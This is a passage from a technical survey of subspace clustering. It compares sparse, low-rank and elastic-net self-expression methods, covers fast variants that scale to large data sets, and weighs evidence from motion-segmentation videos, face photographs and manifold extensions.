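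The gains in accuracy are harder to attribute to better connectivity. You et al. tuned each method for the best accuracy against the true labels. On PIE, a set of face photographs, the elastic net had a clustering error of 47%, compared with 58% and 61% for two implementations of sparse subspace clustering. The elastic net used 82 points to express each photograph, while the other two used 20 to 29, so denser links may explain the improvement. But on the object photographs of Coil-100, the elastic net's error was 31%, compared with 43% and 46%, and all three used about the same number of points. The error weight $\gamma$ also differed there, which may have mattered more than the squared penalty.

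### How post-processing changes the ranking

Experiments that compare penalties often vary the graph construction as well. On the Hopkins 155 videos, Liu and colleagues report errors of 1.71% for low-rank representation and 3.89% for an $\ell_1$ method with the same column-wise error penalty. They built the $\ell_1$ graph from $|C| + |C|^\top$. For the low-rank graph, they took the left singular vectors of $C$, weighted them by the square roots of the singular values, scaled the rows to unit length and squared the inner products between rows.

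Squaring the weights works as a soft threshold. In the example with three lines, where the weights are $1/3$ and $1/6$, squaring makes the true links four times as heavy as the false ones instead of twice. This helps a dense matrix with many small false weights more than a sparse one.

Elhamifar and Vidal measured the effect on Hopkins 155, after correcting a faulty function for computing the error in the original low-rank code:

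| Method | No post-processing | With its own post-processing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 2.79% | 2.18% |
| Low-rank representation | 5.41% | 2.56% |
| LRSC | 4.59% | not applied |

Sparse subspace clustering clearly outperforms low-rank representation when neither method uses post-processing. Low-rank representation does better when only the low-rank matrix is post-processed. When each method uses its own post-processing step, which for sparse subspace clustering means dividing each column by its largest entry, sparse subspace clustering is again better overall, but low-rank representation has a lower error on videos with three motions (4.03% against 4.40%).

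Even the first column does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Elhamifar and Vidal required the weights to sum to one only in the sparse method. In earlier tests on these videos, that constraint alone greatly reduced the error of sparse subspace clustering.

Post-processing can also increase the error. It raised the error of low-rank representation from 0.15% to 13.02% on photographs of ten people's faces after corrupted pixels had been removed separately for each person, but reduced it from 34% to 7% on uncorrected photographs of five people. *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering* (Haeffele, You and Vidal, 2020) attributes much of the reported advantage of deep versions of these methods to post-processing of $C$.

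Image size and the handling of corrupted pixels can matter as much as the choice of penalty. Lu and colleagues reduced images of five people's faces to 30 dimensions and reported errors of 8% to 12% for least-squares regression, 18% for low-rank representation and 23% for sparse subspace clustering. Elhamifar and Vidal's version of the sparse method, which models corrupted pixels, had an average error of 4% on larger images of groups of five people.

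The guarantees in this table are for noise-free data, apart from the elastic net's, which allows a fitting error:

| Method | Penalty on $C$ | Assumption behind the guarantee | Graph | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | Absolute weights | Independence, or enough separation and coverage | Few edges | One $\ell_1$ program per point | One subspace can break into several clusters |
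| Low-rank representation | Nuclear norm | Independence | Dense | Repeated singular value decompositions | False links between dependent subspaces |
| LRSC | Nuclear norm, with denoised data | Independence | Dense | One singular value decomposition for squared errors | Can drop the direction that separates close subspaces |
| Least-squares regression | Squared weights | Independence | Dense | One $N \times N$ inverse | False links between correlated points |
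| Elastic net | Absolute and squared weights | Enough separation and coverage for the chosen $\lambda$ | Denser as $\lambda$ falls | A few small problems per point | False links when outside points enter the oracle region |

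## Scaling to millions of points

Sparse subspace clustering uses the whole data set to express each point, so the computation required grows much faster than the number of points. Most of the faster versions restrict which points can be used to express others, or avoid solving a separate problem for every point.

### Where the time and memory go

Sparse subspace clustering solves $N$ self-expression problems, each with $N - 1$ candidate points. Comparing every point with every other takes about $DN^2$ multiplications, and most solvers need many such passes. Storing $C$ takes $N^2$ entries if it is dense, but only $sN$ if each point uses $s$ others. Spectral clustering then uses the bottom $n$ eigenvectors of an $N \times N$ matrix. A full eigendecomposition takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, but if the graph is sparse, an iterative solver can compute only those $n$ eigenvectors. *Stochastic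 Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Chen, Li and You, 2020) gives the complexity of this computation as order $nsN$.

For a million points in 500 dimensions, with ten clusters and ten links per point, comparing every point with every other once takes $5 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications. A dense coefficient matrix $C$ takes up 8 terabytes, while a sparse one has ten million nonzero weights. Computing the eigenvectors takes about $10^{18}$ operations for a dense graph and a small multiple of $10^8$ for a sparse one. With a sparse graph, finding the neighbours is therefore the slowest step.

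Methods with a dense $C$ usually run out of memory first. On the 70,000 digits of MNIST, one copy of $C$ takes 39 gigabytes, and Chen and colleagues could not run least-squares regression or LRSC with 64 gigabytes of memory.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) replaces the $\ell_1$ program with a greedy search. To express $x_i$, it works as follows:

1. Set the residual $q$ to $x_i$, with no points selected.
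2. Select the data point $x_j$ with the largest $|x_j^\top q|$, excluding $x_i$ itself.
3. Project $x_i$ onto the span of the selected points, and let $q$ be the part left over.
4. Stop when $q$ is close to zero or the number of selected points reaches a limit. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The weights come from the last projection. In the earlier example with four points in a plane, $p_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ has inner products of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96 with $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$, so OMP selects $p_4$ first. The residual is $(-0.17, 0.22)$, which has a larger absolute inner product with $p_2$ than with $p_1$, so OMP selects $p_2$ next. The result is $0.75\,p_4 + 0.35\,p_2$, the same as the $\ell_1$ solution.

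For independent subspaces, You and colleagues prove that OMP is subspace-preserving if it runs until the residual is exactly zero. It may select points from other subspaces, but their final weights are zero. The guarantee no longer holds if OMP stops early, because those points can then keep nonzero weights.

For other subspaces, every selected point has to be right. If the points selected so far all come from $S_\ell$, the residual also lies in $S_\ell$. OMP then selects another point from $S_\ell$ as long as none from outside has a larger inner product with the residual. Let $r_\ell$ be the smallest inradius of the points in $S_\ell$ after removing any one of them. The conditions for the two methods have the same form:

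$$\ell_1: \; \max_{v,\,x} |\langle v, x \rangle| < r_\ell, \qquad \text{OMP}: \; \max_{w,\,x} |\langle w, x \rangle| < r_\ell.$$

Here $x$ ranges over the points outside $S_\ell$, $v$ over the dual directions, and $w$ over the directions of all the residuals that OMP would produce using only points from $S_\ell$. With 200 points in a 10-dimensional subspace, there are 200 dual directions but up to 2,000 residual directions, so the condition for OMP is usually harder to meet.

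A simpler sufficient condition for OMP is that every inner product between points from different subspaces is below $r_\ell^2$ in absolute value. If $r_\ell = 0.87$, as it is for six evenly spaced points in a plane, points from different subspaces must be more than 41° apart. If both the subspaces and the points are random, the theorem for OMP allows the same subspace dimensions as the theorem for the $\ell_1$ program, but guarantees success with a slightly lower probability.

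In You and colleagues' tests, OMP had more false links but often a lower clustering error:

| Data | Method | Weight on wrong subspaces | Clustering error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 MNIST digits | OMP | 33% | 8.8% | 761 s |
| | $\ell_1$ | 16% | 14.4% | 13,605 s |
| 2,432 faces of 38 people | OMP | 20% | 22.4% | 109 s |
| | $\ell_1$ | 15% | 31.0% | 1,851 s |

Their largest test used 99,990 synthetic points on five 6-dimensional subspaces of a 9-dimensional space. They ran the $\ell_1$ program only up to 6,000 points, where OMP was already 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. The $\ell_1$ program was more accurate on these data, but the accuracy gap shrank as the points became denser.

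OMP still compares each point with all the others at every step, so its cost is about $sDN^2$. A subspace-preserving solution uses at most $d$ points from a $d$-dimensional subspace, so over-segmentation remains a risk.

### Thresholding and nearest subspace neighbours

Heckel and Bölcskei's thresholding method links each point to those at the smallest angles to it. It makes only one pass, as if OMP made all its selections at the first step. Nearest-subspace-neighbour search, from Park and colleagues, instead adds one point at a time, choosing the one with the longest projection onto the span of the starting point and the points already collected. The user sets the maximum dimension of that span.

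For example, suppose we want two neighbours for $x = (1, 0, 0)$ from the plane $z = 0$, which also contains $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Another subspace contains $(0.71, 0, 0.71)$. Thresholding selects $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and then, wrongly, $(0.71, 0, 0.71)$, because $(0, 1, 0)$ is perpendicular to $x$. Nearest-subspace search also selects $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ first, but this point and $x$ span the whole plane. The projection of $(0, 1, 0)$ onto that span has length 1, compared with 0.71 for the wrong point, so the search selects $(0, 1, 0)$ next. OMP does too, because the inner product with its residual is 0.48 in absolute value for $(0, 1, 0)$ and 0.25 for the wrong point.

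Like thresholding, nearest-subspace search has a guarantee that the final clusters are correct when the points are random. If the subspaces are also random, the guarantee for thresholding allows subspace dimensions up to order $D/\log N$. The guarantee for nearest-subspace search allows dimensions up to order $D \log m/\log(dN)$, where $m$ is the number of points per subspace, so this limit hardly shrinks as the data set grows. Park and colleagues also analyse a version without spectral clustering, which repeatedly takes the candidate subspace that contains the most points and removes those points.

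### Exemplars

If only $M$ of the $N$ points can be used to express other points, one pass of comparisons takes about $DNM$ operations instead of $DN^2$. The simplest way to do this is to cluster a small sample and classify the rest. *A Unified Framework for Representation-based Subspace Clustering of Out-of-sample and Large-scale Data* (2013) assigns each remaining point to the group that expresses it with the smallest error. Spectral clustering runs only on the sample, but a bad sample can miss a subspace.

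Exemplar-based subspace clustering, which Chong You and colleagues introduced in 2018, chooses the $M$ points more carefully. For a set of exemplars $E$, the cost of expressing $x_i$ is

$$f(x_i, E) = \min_c \; \sum_{j \in E} |c_j| + \frac{\lambda}{2} \Big\| x_i - \sum_{j \in E} c_j x_j \Big\|^2,$$

and the aim is to find the $M$ exemplars for which the largest cost over all data points is as small as possible. With an exact fit, this cost is the factor by which the polytope of the exemplars must grow to reach $x_i$. The best exemplars therefore need the least growth to reach every data point.

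Finding the best set of exemplars exactly is impractical, so farthest-first search starts with a random point and repeatedly adds the point with the highest cost. Adding an exemplar can only lower a point's cost, so an old cost is an upper limit on the current one, and the search does not have to recompute every cost in each round. It recomputes costs from the highest old value down and stops for that round once an updated cost is at least as high as all the remaining old values.

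When the subspaces are independent and the fit is exact, the guarantee has a short proof. A point outside the span of the exemplars has infinite cost, so the search keeps adding such points until the exemplars span all the data. This takes $\sum_\ell d_\ell$ points. By independence, they include $d_\ell$ linearly independent points from each $S_\ell$, so every data point has a subspace-preserving expression.

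Judging exemplars by the largest cost over all points gives a small group as much influence as a large one. Suppose 20 points lie in a 5-dimensional subspace and 10,000 lie elsewhere. A random sample of 100 contains on average 0.2 points from the small group. With $\lambda = 10$, a point perpendicular to all the exemplars has a cost of 5, while a point with an identical copy among them has a cost of only 0.95. Farthest-first search will therefore soon select from the small group if the other exemplars express it badly. It is also likely to select outliers, because they too have a high cost, which Soltanolkotabi and Candès use to detect them.

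The 2018 method links points with similar weights on the exemplars, then applies spectral clustering to the graph of all the points. *A fast and Accurate Similarity-constrained Subspace Clustering Framework for Unsupervised Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2021) suggests that a better first exemplar and a smaller search space could speed up exemplar selection.

Dyer and colleagues also use a subset of the columns of $X$ in their self-expressive decompositions. They select columns one at a time to be as different from each other as possible, then write every point as a sparse combination of the selected columns. Their guarantee also covers independent subspaces.

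### Column dropout

Chen and colleagues drop columns of $X$ at random, many times over. This makes each problem smaller and also gives denser links. Let $\xi_j$ be 0 with probability $\delta$ and $1/(1-\delta)$ otherwise, so that its mean is 1. For unit-length points, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E} \Big\| x_i - \sum_j \xi_j c_{ji} x_j \Big\|^2 = \| x_i - X c_i \|^2 + \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta} \sum_j c_{ji}^2.$$

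The last term comes from the variance of $\xi_j$, which is $\delta/(1-\delta)$. On average, dropout is therefore the same as least-squares regression with $\eta = \delta/(1-\delta)$, which is 1 if we drop half the columns and 9 if we drop 90%.

To keep the graph sparse, the algorithm combines dropout with OMP:

1. Draw $T$ random subsets of the data, each containing a share $1-\delta$ of the points.
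2. For each subset, use a version of OMP to express $x_i$ through at most $s$ points, with an added penalty $\lambda \|b^{(t)} - c_i\|^2$ that keeps the weights $b^{(t)}$ close to a shared vector $c_i$.
3. Set $c_i$ to the average of the $T$ solutions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $c_i$ stops changing, which took three to five rounds on real data.

The average can have up to $sT$ nonzero weights, which is 150 when $s = 10$ and $T = 15$. As with anchors, near-duplicates cause less trouble. However, the equivalence with least squares assumes no limit on the number of points used, and Chen and colleagues do not prove that the rounds converge.

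They compared several fast methods on all of MNIST and on 12,390 photographs of German traffic signs (GTSRB), in 14 groups of very different sizes:

| Method | MNIST error | MNIST time | GTSRB error | GTSRB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMP | 18.4% | 281 s | 17.5% | 15 s |
| Anchors (SR-SSC) | 12.8% | 585 s | 21.6% | 223 s |
| Exemplars | 9.1% | 597 s | 9.8% | 32 s |
| Elastic net | 6.3% | 933 s | 14.0% | 33 s |
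| Dropout, one round | 3.7% | 219 s | 4.8% | 3 s |
| Dropout with consensus | 3.7% | 417 s | 4.5% | 7 s |

Exemplars did better than the elastic net on the unbalanced traffic signs and worse on the digits, where the classes are nearly equal in size. Dropout had the lowest error on both, even though it put 30% of its weight on wrong subspaces on MNIST, compared with 15% for the elastic net. Its graphs were better connected within each group. Rounds after the first brought almost no improvement.

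The times favour dropout because they count only the slowest of the 15 parallel subproblems plus spectral clustering. Chen and colleagues also tuned every method against the true labels. Times from different papers are not comparable. On the faces of 38 people, for example, OMP had the same error as in the earlier tests but took 2.5 seconds instead of 109. For OMP and dropout, the spectral step uses an iterative solver on the full sparse graph, so its result is exact up to numerical precision.

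### Networks that predict the weights

A trained network can replace the separate optimization problem for each point. According to *Inv-SENnet* (2022), SENet computes each weight from the two points involved, $c_{ji} = f(x_j, x_i; \Theta)$, and trains the shared parameters $\Theta$ to express each point accurately as a weighted sum of the others. The number of parameters does not depend on $N$, and the network can also compute weights for new points. In *Learning Self-Expression Metrics for Scalable and Inductive Subspace Clustering* (2020), Busch, Faerman and colleagues train a similar network and prove that it can recover independent subspaces exactly.

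*Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRO-DSC, which trains two networks in small batches. One network computes new features for the points. The other gives each point a unit vector $y_i$, and the matrix of inner products $y_i^\top y_j$ is rescaled by rows and columns to give the weights. The method expresses the points in a batch only through each other, so each batch needs enough points from every subspace. In a batch of 1,000 photographs from 1,000 equally common categories, most photographs would have no more than two others from their own category.

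Meng and colleagues tested PRO-DSC on ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, using features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The clustering errors on these features were:

| Method | Clustering error |
|---|---|
| PRO-DSC | 35.0% |
| Elastic net | 40.3% |
| K-means | 46.1% |
| SENet | 46.8% |
| OMP | 55.9% |

SENet did no better than K-means, so predicting the weights with a network does not by itself explain PRO-DSC's result. The new features probably matter more.

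Meng and colleagues report a time of 90 seconds and 2.3 gigabytes of memory for PRO-DSC on ImageNet-1k. The time probably covers only part of the training, since the same method took over two hours on just 7,200 images in a later comparison. Batches do not reduce the time or memory needed for the final clustering, because PRO-DSC computes the full matrix of weights for a separate test set and applies ordinary spectral clustering to it. For 50,000 test points, that matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

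### Factorised graphs

Two recent methods avoid the $N \times N$ matrix in both steps. *Scalable Deep Subspace Clustering Network* (Mrabah, Bouguessa and Sami, 2025) introduces SDSNet, which approximates the least-squares solution with a product of thin matrices built from a few landmark points. Its successor, *LoomSC* (Mrabah, Melki and colleagues, 2026), learns features and an $N \times m$ matrix $P$ with orthonormal columns together, and uses $C = PP^\top$. For fixed features, the best such $C$ is a truncated version of the $VV^\top$ of low-rank representation. LoomSC's guarantee, like that of low-rank representation, requires independent subspaces.

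LoomSC squares the entries of $C$ to get the graph weights. If $p_i$ is row $i$ of $P$, written as a column vector, then

$$w_{ij} = (p_i^\top p_j)^2 = \langle p_i p_i^\top, \, p_j p_j^\top \rangle.$$

Each weight is thus an inner product of two symmetric $m \times m$ matrices, each with $q = m(m+1)/2$ distinct entries. The eigenvectors of the whole graph can then be computed exactly by solving a $q \times q$ problem, whose size does not depend on $N$. SDSNet uses a similar reduction. In both methods the spectral step is exact, but the graph only approximates the least-squares graph.

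The largest LoomSC run clustered 500,000 synthetic points in 362 seconds, with an error of at most 0.2%. A method based on selecting representatives took 1,054 seconds to reach about the same accuracy, and a simpler anchor method took 125 seconds but had an error of about 6%. The run extends a test with ten random subspaces of 6 to 12 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. Their dimensions add up to at most 120, so the subspaces are almost certainly independent, which is the easiest case.

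The results on real images provide little evidence about scaling. The largest set had 7,200 images, and with $m = 380$ the reduced problem has dimension 72,390, ten times that of the original graph. The reported times also look too short to include training. LoomSC's listed time for 400 face photographs is 0.24 seconds, which would allow only 24 microseconds for each of its 10,000 passes through the data. The comparisons with other methods are also doubtful. Mrabah and colleagues report an error of 86% for column dropout on the object photographs of Coil-100, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured 21%.

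## Evidence from motion segmentation and face clustering

Low clustering error alone does not show that data lie on a union of subspaces. Groups that are far apart are easy to separate whatever their shape, and, as Li and colleagues point out, spectral clustering can often produce perfect labels from an imperfect graph. Better evidence comes from data for which the dimension of each subspace can be predicted from physics. The two standard examples are videos of moving objects and photographs of faces under changing light.

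### Why the tracks of a rigid object span at most four dimensions

The track of a point through $F$ frames of a video has two image coordinates per frame, so it is a vector of length $2F$. An affine camera, which ignores the way distant things look smaller, is a good approximation when an object is much farther from the camera than it is deep. If a point has the fixed position $p$ on the object, such a camera places it in frame $f$ at

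$$x_f = A_f\, p + t_f.$$

The $2 \times 3$ matrix $A_f$ combines the object's rotation with the camera's projection, and $t_f$ is a shift. Because the object is rigid, $A_f$ and $t_f$ are the same for all its points. Stacking the frames gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ \vdots \\ x_F \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & t_1 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ A_F & t_F \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

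Every track of the object is therefore a combination of the same four columns, so the tracks lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most 4. Since the last weight is always 1, they also lie in an affine subspace of dimension at most 3.

Different motions have different matrices, but their subspaces can overlap. When a fixed camera films a car driving straight past a building, each point on the building has a track that repeats the same two coordinates in every frame, and such constant tracks form a plane. Because the car does not turn, each of its tracks is a constant track plus a displacement that all the car's points share. The car's tracks therefore lie on a parallel plane, whose three-dimensional linear span contains every track of the building, so the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces is zero. Requiring the weights to sum to one helps because no such combination of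 the car's tracks gives a constant track.

### Hopkins 155

Tron and Vidal (2007), in *A Benchmark for the Comparison of 3-D Motion Segmentation Algorithms*, introduced the 155 videos because researchers had usually tested each method on a few sequences, which often differed from method to method. The videos show checkerboards, traffic and articulated objects. Two parts of an articulated object that are joined at a point share the track of the joint, so their subspaces intersect. Of the videos, 120 have two motions and 35 have three. A two-motion video has on average 266 tracks over 30 frames, or 266 points in 60 dimensions.

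Elhamifar and Vidal used the true labels to compute the singular values of several individual motions. The first four were clearly nonzero and the rest were very close to zero. When they subtracted the mean track, only the first three were clearly nonzero. This result is the most direct evidence for the model in these data because it agrees with the derivation and does not depend on any clustering algorithm.

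The clustering errors are less informative. With smallest principal angles below 10°, the videos sound difficult, but for almost all tracks the few nearest neighbours belong to the same motion. A method can therefore do well by looking only at neighbours. Local subspace affinity, an older method that fits a small subspace around each track using its eight nearest neighbours, had an error of less than 5%:

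| Method | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 2.18% | 0.00% |
| Low-rank representation with post-processing | 2.56% | 0.00% |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 4.10% | 0.00% |
| LRSC | 4.59% | 0.60% |
| Local subspace affinity | 4.86% | 0.89% |
| Low-rank representation | 5.41% | 0.53% |

A median of zero means that the method made no mistakes on at least half of the videos, so a minority of hard videos accounts for most of the mean. Projecting the tracks of $n$ motions onto their first $4n$ principal components raised the mean error only slightly, to 2.41% for the sparse method and 5.98% for low-rank representation without post-processing. A small change is expected if $n$ motions together span at most $4n$ dimensions.

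The ranking of the methods is fragile. After Elhamifar and Vidal corrected the faulty scoring script in the low-rank code, they measured higher errors for both LRSC and low-rank representation with post-processing than the methods' developers had published. Spectral curvature clustering also did worse in their test than in its developers' own. *Motion Segmentation by SCC on the Hopkins 155 Database* gives errors of 1.41% for two motions and 4.85% for three. The average weighted by number of videos is 2.19%, which is level with the sparse method's error and about half of what Elhamifar and Vidal measured for spectral curvature clustering.

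Every method also received the true number of motions, and Elhamifar and Vidal chose different parameters for videos and for faces. A user without labels can't choose parameters by comparing their errors. For the sparse method on the videos, the choice of penalty hardly matters, since the error stayed below 2.5% over a wide range of penalties.

### Why the images of a face span about nine dimensions

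A matte surface reflects light equally in all directions. At a given pixel, let $\rho$ be the share of light that the surface reflects and $n$ the unit vector perpendicular to it. A distant light of unit strength in direction $\omega$ then produces the brightness

$$\rho \, \max(0,\; n^\top \omega).$$

The maximum is there because a patch of skin that faces away from the light is dark, not negatively bright. Without it, brightness would be linear in the three components of $\omega$, and all images of the face would lie in a three-dimensional subspace. With it, we need an approximation. The best least-squares fit by a quadratic on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ is

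$$\max(0, t) \approx \tfrac{3}{32} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t + \tfrac{15}{32}\,t^2,$$

which is never off by more than 0.094 and accounts for 99.2% of the function's mean square.

Substituting $t = n^\top\omega$ gives a quadratic polynomial in $n_x$, $n_y$ and $n_z$. It has ten terms, but $n_x^2 + n_y^2 + n_z^2 = 1$ makes one of them redundant. Every image is therefore close to a combination of nine fixed images, which we get by multiplying $\rho$ at each pixel by

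$$1,\; n_x,\; n_y,\; n_z,\; n_x n_y,\; n_x n_z,\; n_y n_z,\; n_x^2,\; n_y^2.$$

Changing the light changes only the nine weights. Adding more lights adds their weights, so the result also holds for complicated lighting.

Basri and Jacobs proved the nine-dimensional result with spherical harmonics, as *Nine Points of Light* recounts. It requires a convex surface and a fixed pose, so that each pixel always shows the same patch of skin. Real faces are not convex, so the nose can cast a shadow on the cheek. *Nine Points of Light* reports that images with such shadows still fit a low-dimensional subspace well, though one of slightly higher dimension. Shiny skin also violates the assumptions. The prediction for faces is therefore approximate even in theory, whereas the prediction for tracks is exact under an affine camera.

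### Extended Yale B

Extended Yale B contains 64 photographs of each of 38 people. Elhamifar and Vidal reduced the photographs to $48 \times 42$ pixels, so each is a vector with 2,016 entries. The curve of singular values for one person's photographs bends at about the ninth value and then decays gradually instead of falling to zero. They attribute this gradual decay to cast shadows and highlights, which change a few pixels a lot, and they included the program's sparse error term to absorb these changes.

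Faces test the subspace model harder than the videos do. The smallest principal angles are larger, between 10° and 20°, but many photographs have a nearest neighbour that shows a different person, probably because two people lit from the left can look more alike, pixel by pixel, than one person lit from the left and from the right. Methods that rely on neighbours fail accordingly. The table gives the mean errors for ten people, on the original photographs and after two kinds of clean-up:

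| Method | Original | Cleaned all together | Cleaned person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 10.94% | 11.46% | 0.89% |
| Low-rank representation with post-processing | 22.92% | 32.55% | 13.02% |
| LRSC | 30.36% | 21.82% | 0.00% |
| Low-rank representation | 38.85% | 35.89% | 0.15% |
| Local subspace affinity | 60.42% | 62.40% | 35.31% |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 73.02% | 63.07% | 63.80% |

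The clean-up used robust PCA to split the data matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, then kept only the low-rank part. Applying it to each person's photographs separately brought the clustering error of three of the methods close to zero. The angles between people's subspaces are therefore wide enough for self-expression, and the original photographs are difficult because they are corrupted. Ten subspaces of dimension 9 need only 90 of the 2,016 dimensions, so they can easily be independent, which would explain why the low-rank methods do so well here.

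However, this clean-up requires the labels, so it is not usable in practice. It also pushes each person's photographs towards a low-dimensional subspace, so the near-zero errors show that the methods work when the model holds, but not that the original photographs fit the model. Cleaning all the photographs together needs no labels, but it did not help the sparse method. Elhamifar and Vidal suggest that it pulls everyone's photographs into a common subspace, reducing the angles between different people's subspaces.

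The figures for ten people also come from very few trials. Elhamifar and Vidal divided the 38 people into three groups of ten and one of eight, then tested every combination of people within each group, which gave 163 pairs but only three sets of ten. For the sets of ten, the sparse method's median error on the original photographs was 5.63%, about half its mean, so its error on one set must have been above 21%. For pairs, the mean error was 1.86%. In You, Robinson and Vidal's later test on all 38 people, the sparse program had a 31% error, although the space has more than enough dimensions for 38 subspaces of dimension 9.

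### Digits, objects and natural images

No comparable law makes all handwritten sevens, or all photographs of dogs, combinations of a few fixed images. Elhamifar and Vidal list digits with different rotations, positions and thicknesses as an example of low-dimensional subspaces, but shifted copies of even one image can span many dimensions. For example, a single bright pixel moved to 28 positions gives 28 mutually perpendicular images, which span 28 dimensions. Li, You and Vidal measured an error of about 30% for the sparse method on 256-pixel images of digits. You, Li and colleagues measured errors of 43% to 46% on Coil-100, which contains photographs of objects from different angles.

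The results are even worse on data sets that were not chosen for having subspace structure. *CLUBench* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 algorithms on 131 data sets, most of them tables of measurements. It reports clustering error and normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the true classes and 1 if they match perfectly.

| Method | Error, default settings | Error, best settings | Mutual information, best settings |
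|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 41.2% | 31.2% | 0.42 |
| K-means | 40.7% | 36.4% | 0.38 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 48.2% | 43.0% | 0.21 |
| Column dropout | 48.3% | 45.1% | 0.21 |
| Low-rank representation | 53.7% | 47.1% | 0.20 |

Here "spectral clustering" uses a graph based on distances, and the best settings are chosen for each data set using the true labels. Even with that help, the subspace methods do worse than K-means. They also form a tight group in a plot of how the algorithms performed across all the data sets, which suggests that they tend to fail on the same data. These results show that a union of subspaces is a poor default assumption, but we can learn little from them about how the algorithms perform when that assumption holds. Some of the data sets, for example, have only two dimensions, where the only useful subspaces are lines.

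Features from pretrained networks make images much easier to cluster. DEC, which trains its own network, had an error of 69.9% on the original images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Xiao and colleagues measured errors of 20.4% for DEC and 13.4% for K-means on features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. They warn that some of this gain may come from leakage, because the networks may have learned the test categories in training. Two of their test sets, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs, overlap in content with the pretraining data.

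The choice of network can matter far more than the choice of clustering algorithm. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) compares features from CLIP with features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. On photographs of birds, the V-measure, another score with a maximum of 1, was about 0.90 for DINOv2 and 0.71 for CLIP. Switching between hierarchical clustering and a Gaussian mixture changed the V-measure by less than 0.01. These scores are not evidence about subspaces, though, because the features went through t-SNE or UMAP before clustering. Both methods try to keep neighbours together while mapping the data to a few dimensions, and they do not preserve linear structure.

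A more relevant comparison runs self-expression and distance-based methods on the same features. Meng and colleagues did this with CLIP features of several image collections and obtained these errors:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 15 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 16.5% | 47.2% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| Spectral clustering | 20.2% | 33.6% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
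| OMP | 14.5% | 44.4% | 43.3% | 74.4% |
| Elastic net | 4.6% | 33.0% | 35.5% | 42.1% |
| PRO-DSC | 2.8% | 22.7% | 30.2% | 16.0% |

The elastic net does better than both distance-based methods on all four collections. Its lead is large on CIFAR-10 but under one percentage point on CIFAR-100. OMP, which is closer to the original sparse method, does much worse than K-means on the dog collection. PRO-DSC has the lowest errors, but it trains a network to move the features onto separate subspaces, so its success is not evidence that CLIP's features already lay on them. Meng and colleagues begin by observing that real data often deviate from a union of subspaces.

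Even the elastic net's good results might reflect compact clusters away from the origin, which self-expression can group as if they were subspaces. If all the unit vectors in a category lie within 10° of some central direction, the line in that direction accounts for at least 97% of each vector's squared length, and vectors from the same category express each other well. The line then describes little more than the category's mean. To test for further structure, one could subtract each category's mean and check whether the remaining singular values drop sharply, as they do after the third for a rigid motion.

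## Curved manifolds and deep subspace clustering networks

Subspace methods may do badly on digits and natural images because the images in one category form a curved set rather than a flat one. A manifold is a set whose small pieces look almost flat, as a short arc of a circle looks like a line segment. Two main methods extend self-expression to manifolds. Sparse manifold clustering expresses each point through its neighbours, where the manifold is nearly flat. Deep subspace clustering trains a neural network to flatten the manifolds first.

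### Why curvature breaks self-expression

A low-dimensional manifold can have a very high-dimensional linear span. For example, 28 images of a single bright pixel, shifted to a different position in each, lie along a curve, but none is a linear combination of the others.

Meanwhile, points on a different manifold may express a point using weights with a small $\ell_1$ norm. Take two circles around the origin of a plane, with radii 1 and 2 and a data point every 10° on each. If we scale every point to unit length, $(2, 0)$ becomes a copy of $(1, 0)$, and the $\ell_1$ program links the two circles. The program also links them if we leave the points unscaled and require the weights to sum to one. The point $(1, 0)$ lies inside the outer circle, so it is a weighted average of points there, and the weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, the lowest possible. It is not a weighted average of other points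 on its own circle, so every optimal expression of $(1, 0)$ uses the outer circle.

### Sparse manifold clustering and embedding

Elhamifar and Vidal (2011), in *Sparse Manifold Clustering and Embedding*, introduced a program, SMCE, that favours nearby points whose affine span passes close to the point in question. For each point $x_i$ it solves

$$\min_{c_i} \; \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} q_{ji} |c_{ji}| + \frac12 \Big\| \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ji} \frac{x_j - x_i}{\|x_j - x_i\|} \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ji} = 1,$$

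where

$$q_{ji} = \frac{\|x_j - x_i\|}{\sum_{t \neq i} \|x_t - x_i\|}.$$

The first term penalizes a weight more the farther away its point is. The second contains the unit vectors that point from $x_i$ to the other data points, and it is zero when the weighted vectors cancel. If they do, dividing each $c_{ji}$ by the distance to $x_j$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives weights that express $x_i$ exactly as an affine combination of the other points. The vectors need unit length because otherwise very close points would make the second term small whatever direction they lay in.

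For example, suppose $x_i$ is the origin, its neighbours on its own line are at $(\pm 1, 0)$, and a parallel line contains $(0, 0.1)$ and $(\pm 1, 0.1)$. The nearest point, $(0, 0.1)$, is on the wrong line. It is directly above $x_i$, and no data point lies below $x_i$ to cancel its direction. When $\lambda$ is small, the optimal solution gives $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ a weight of 0.5 each. When $\lambda$ is too large, distance dominates and the solution selects $(0, 0.1)$.

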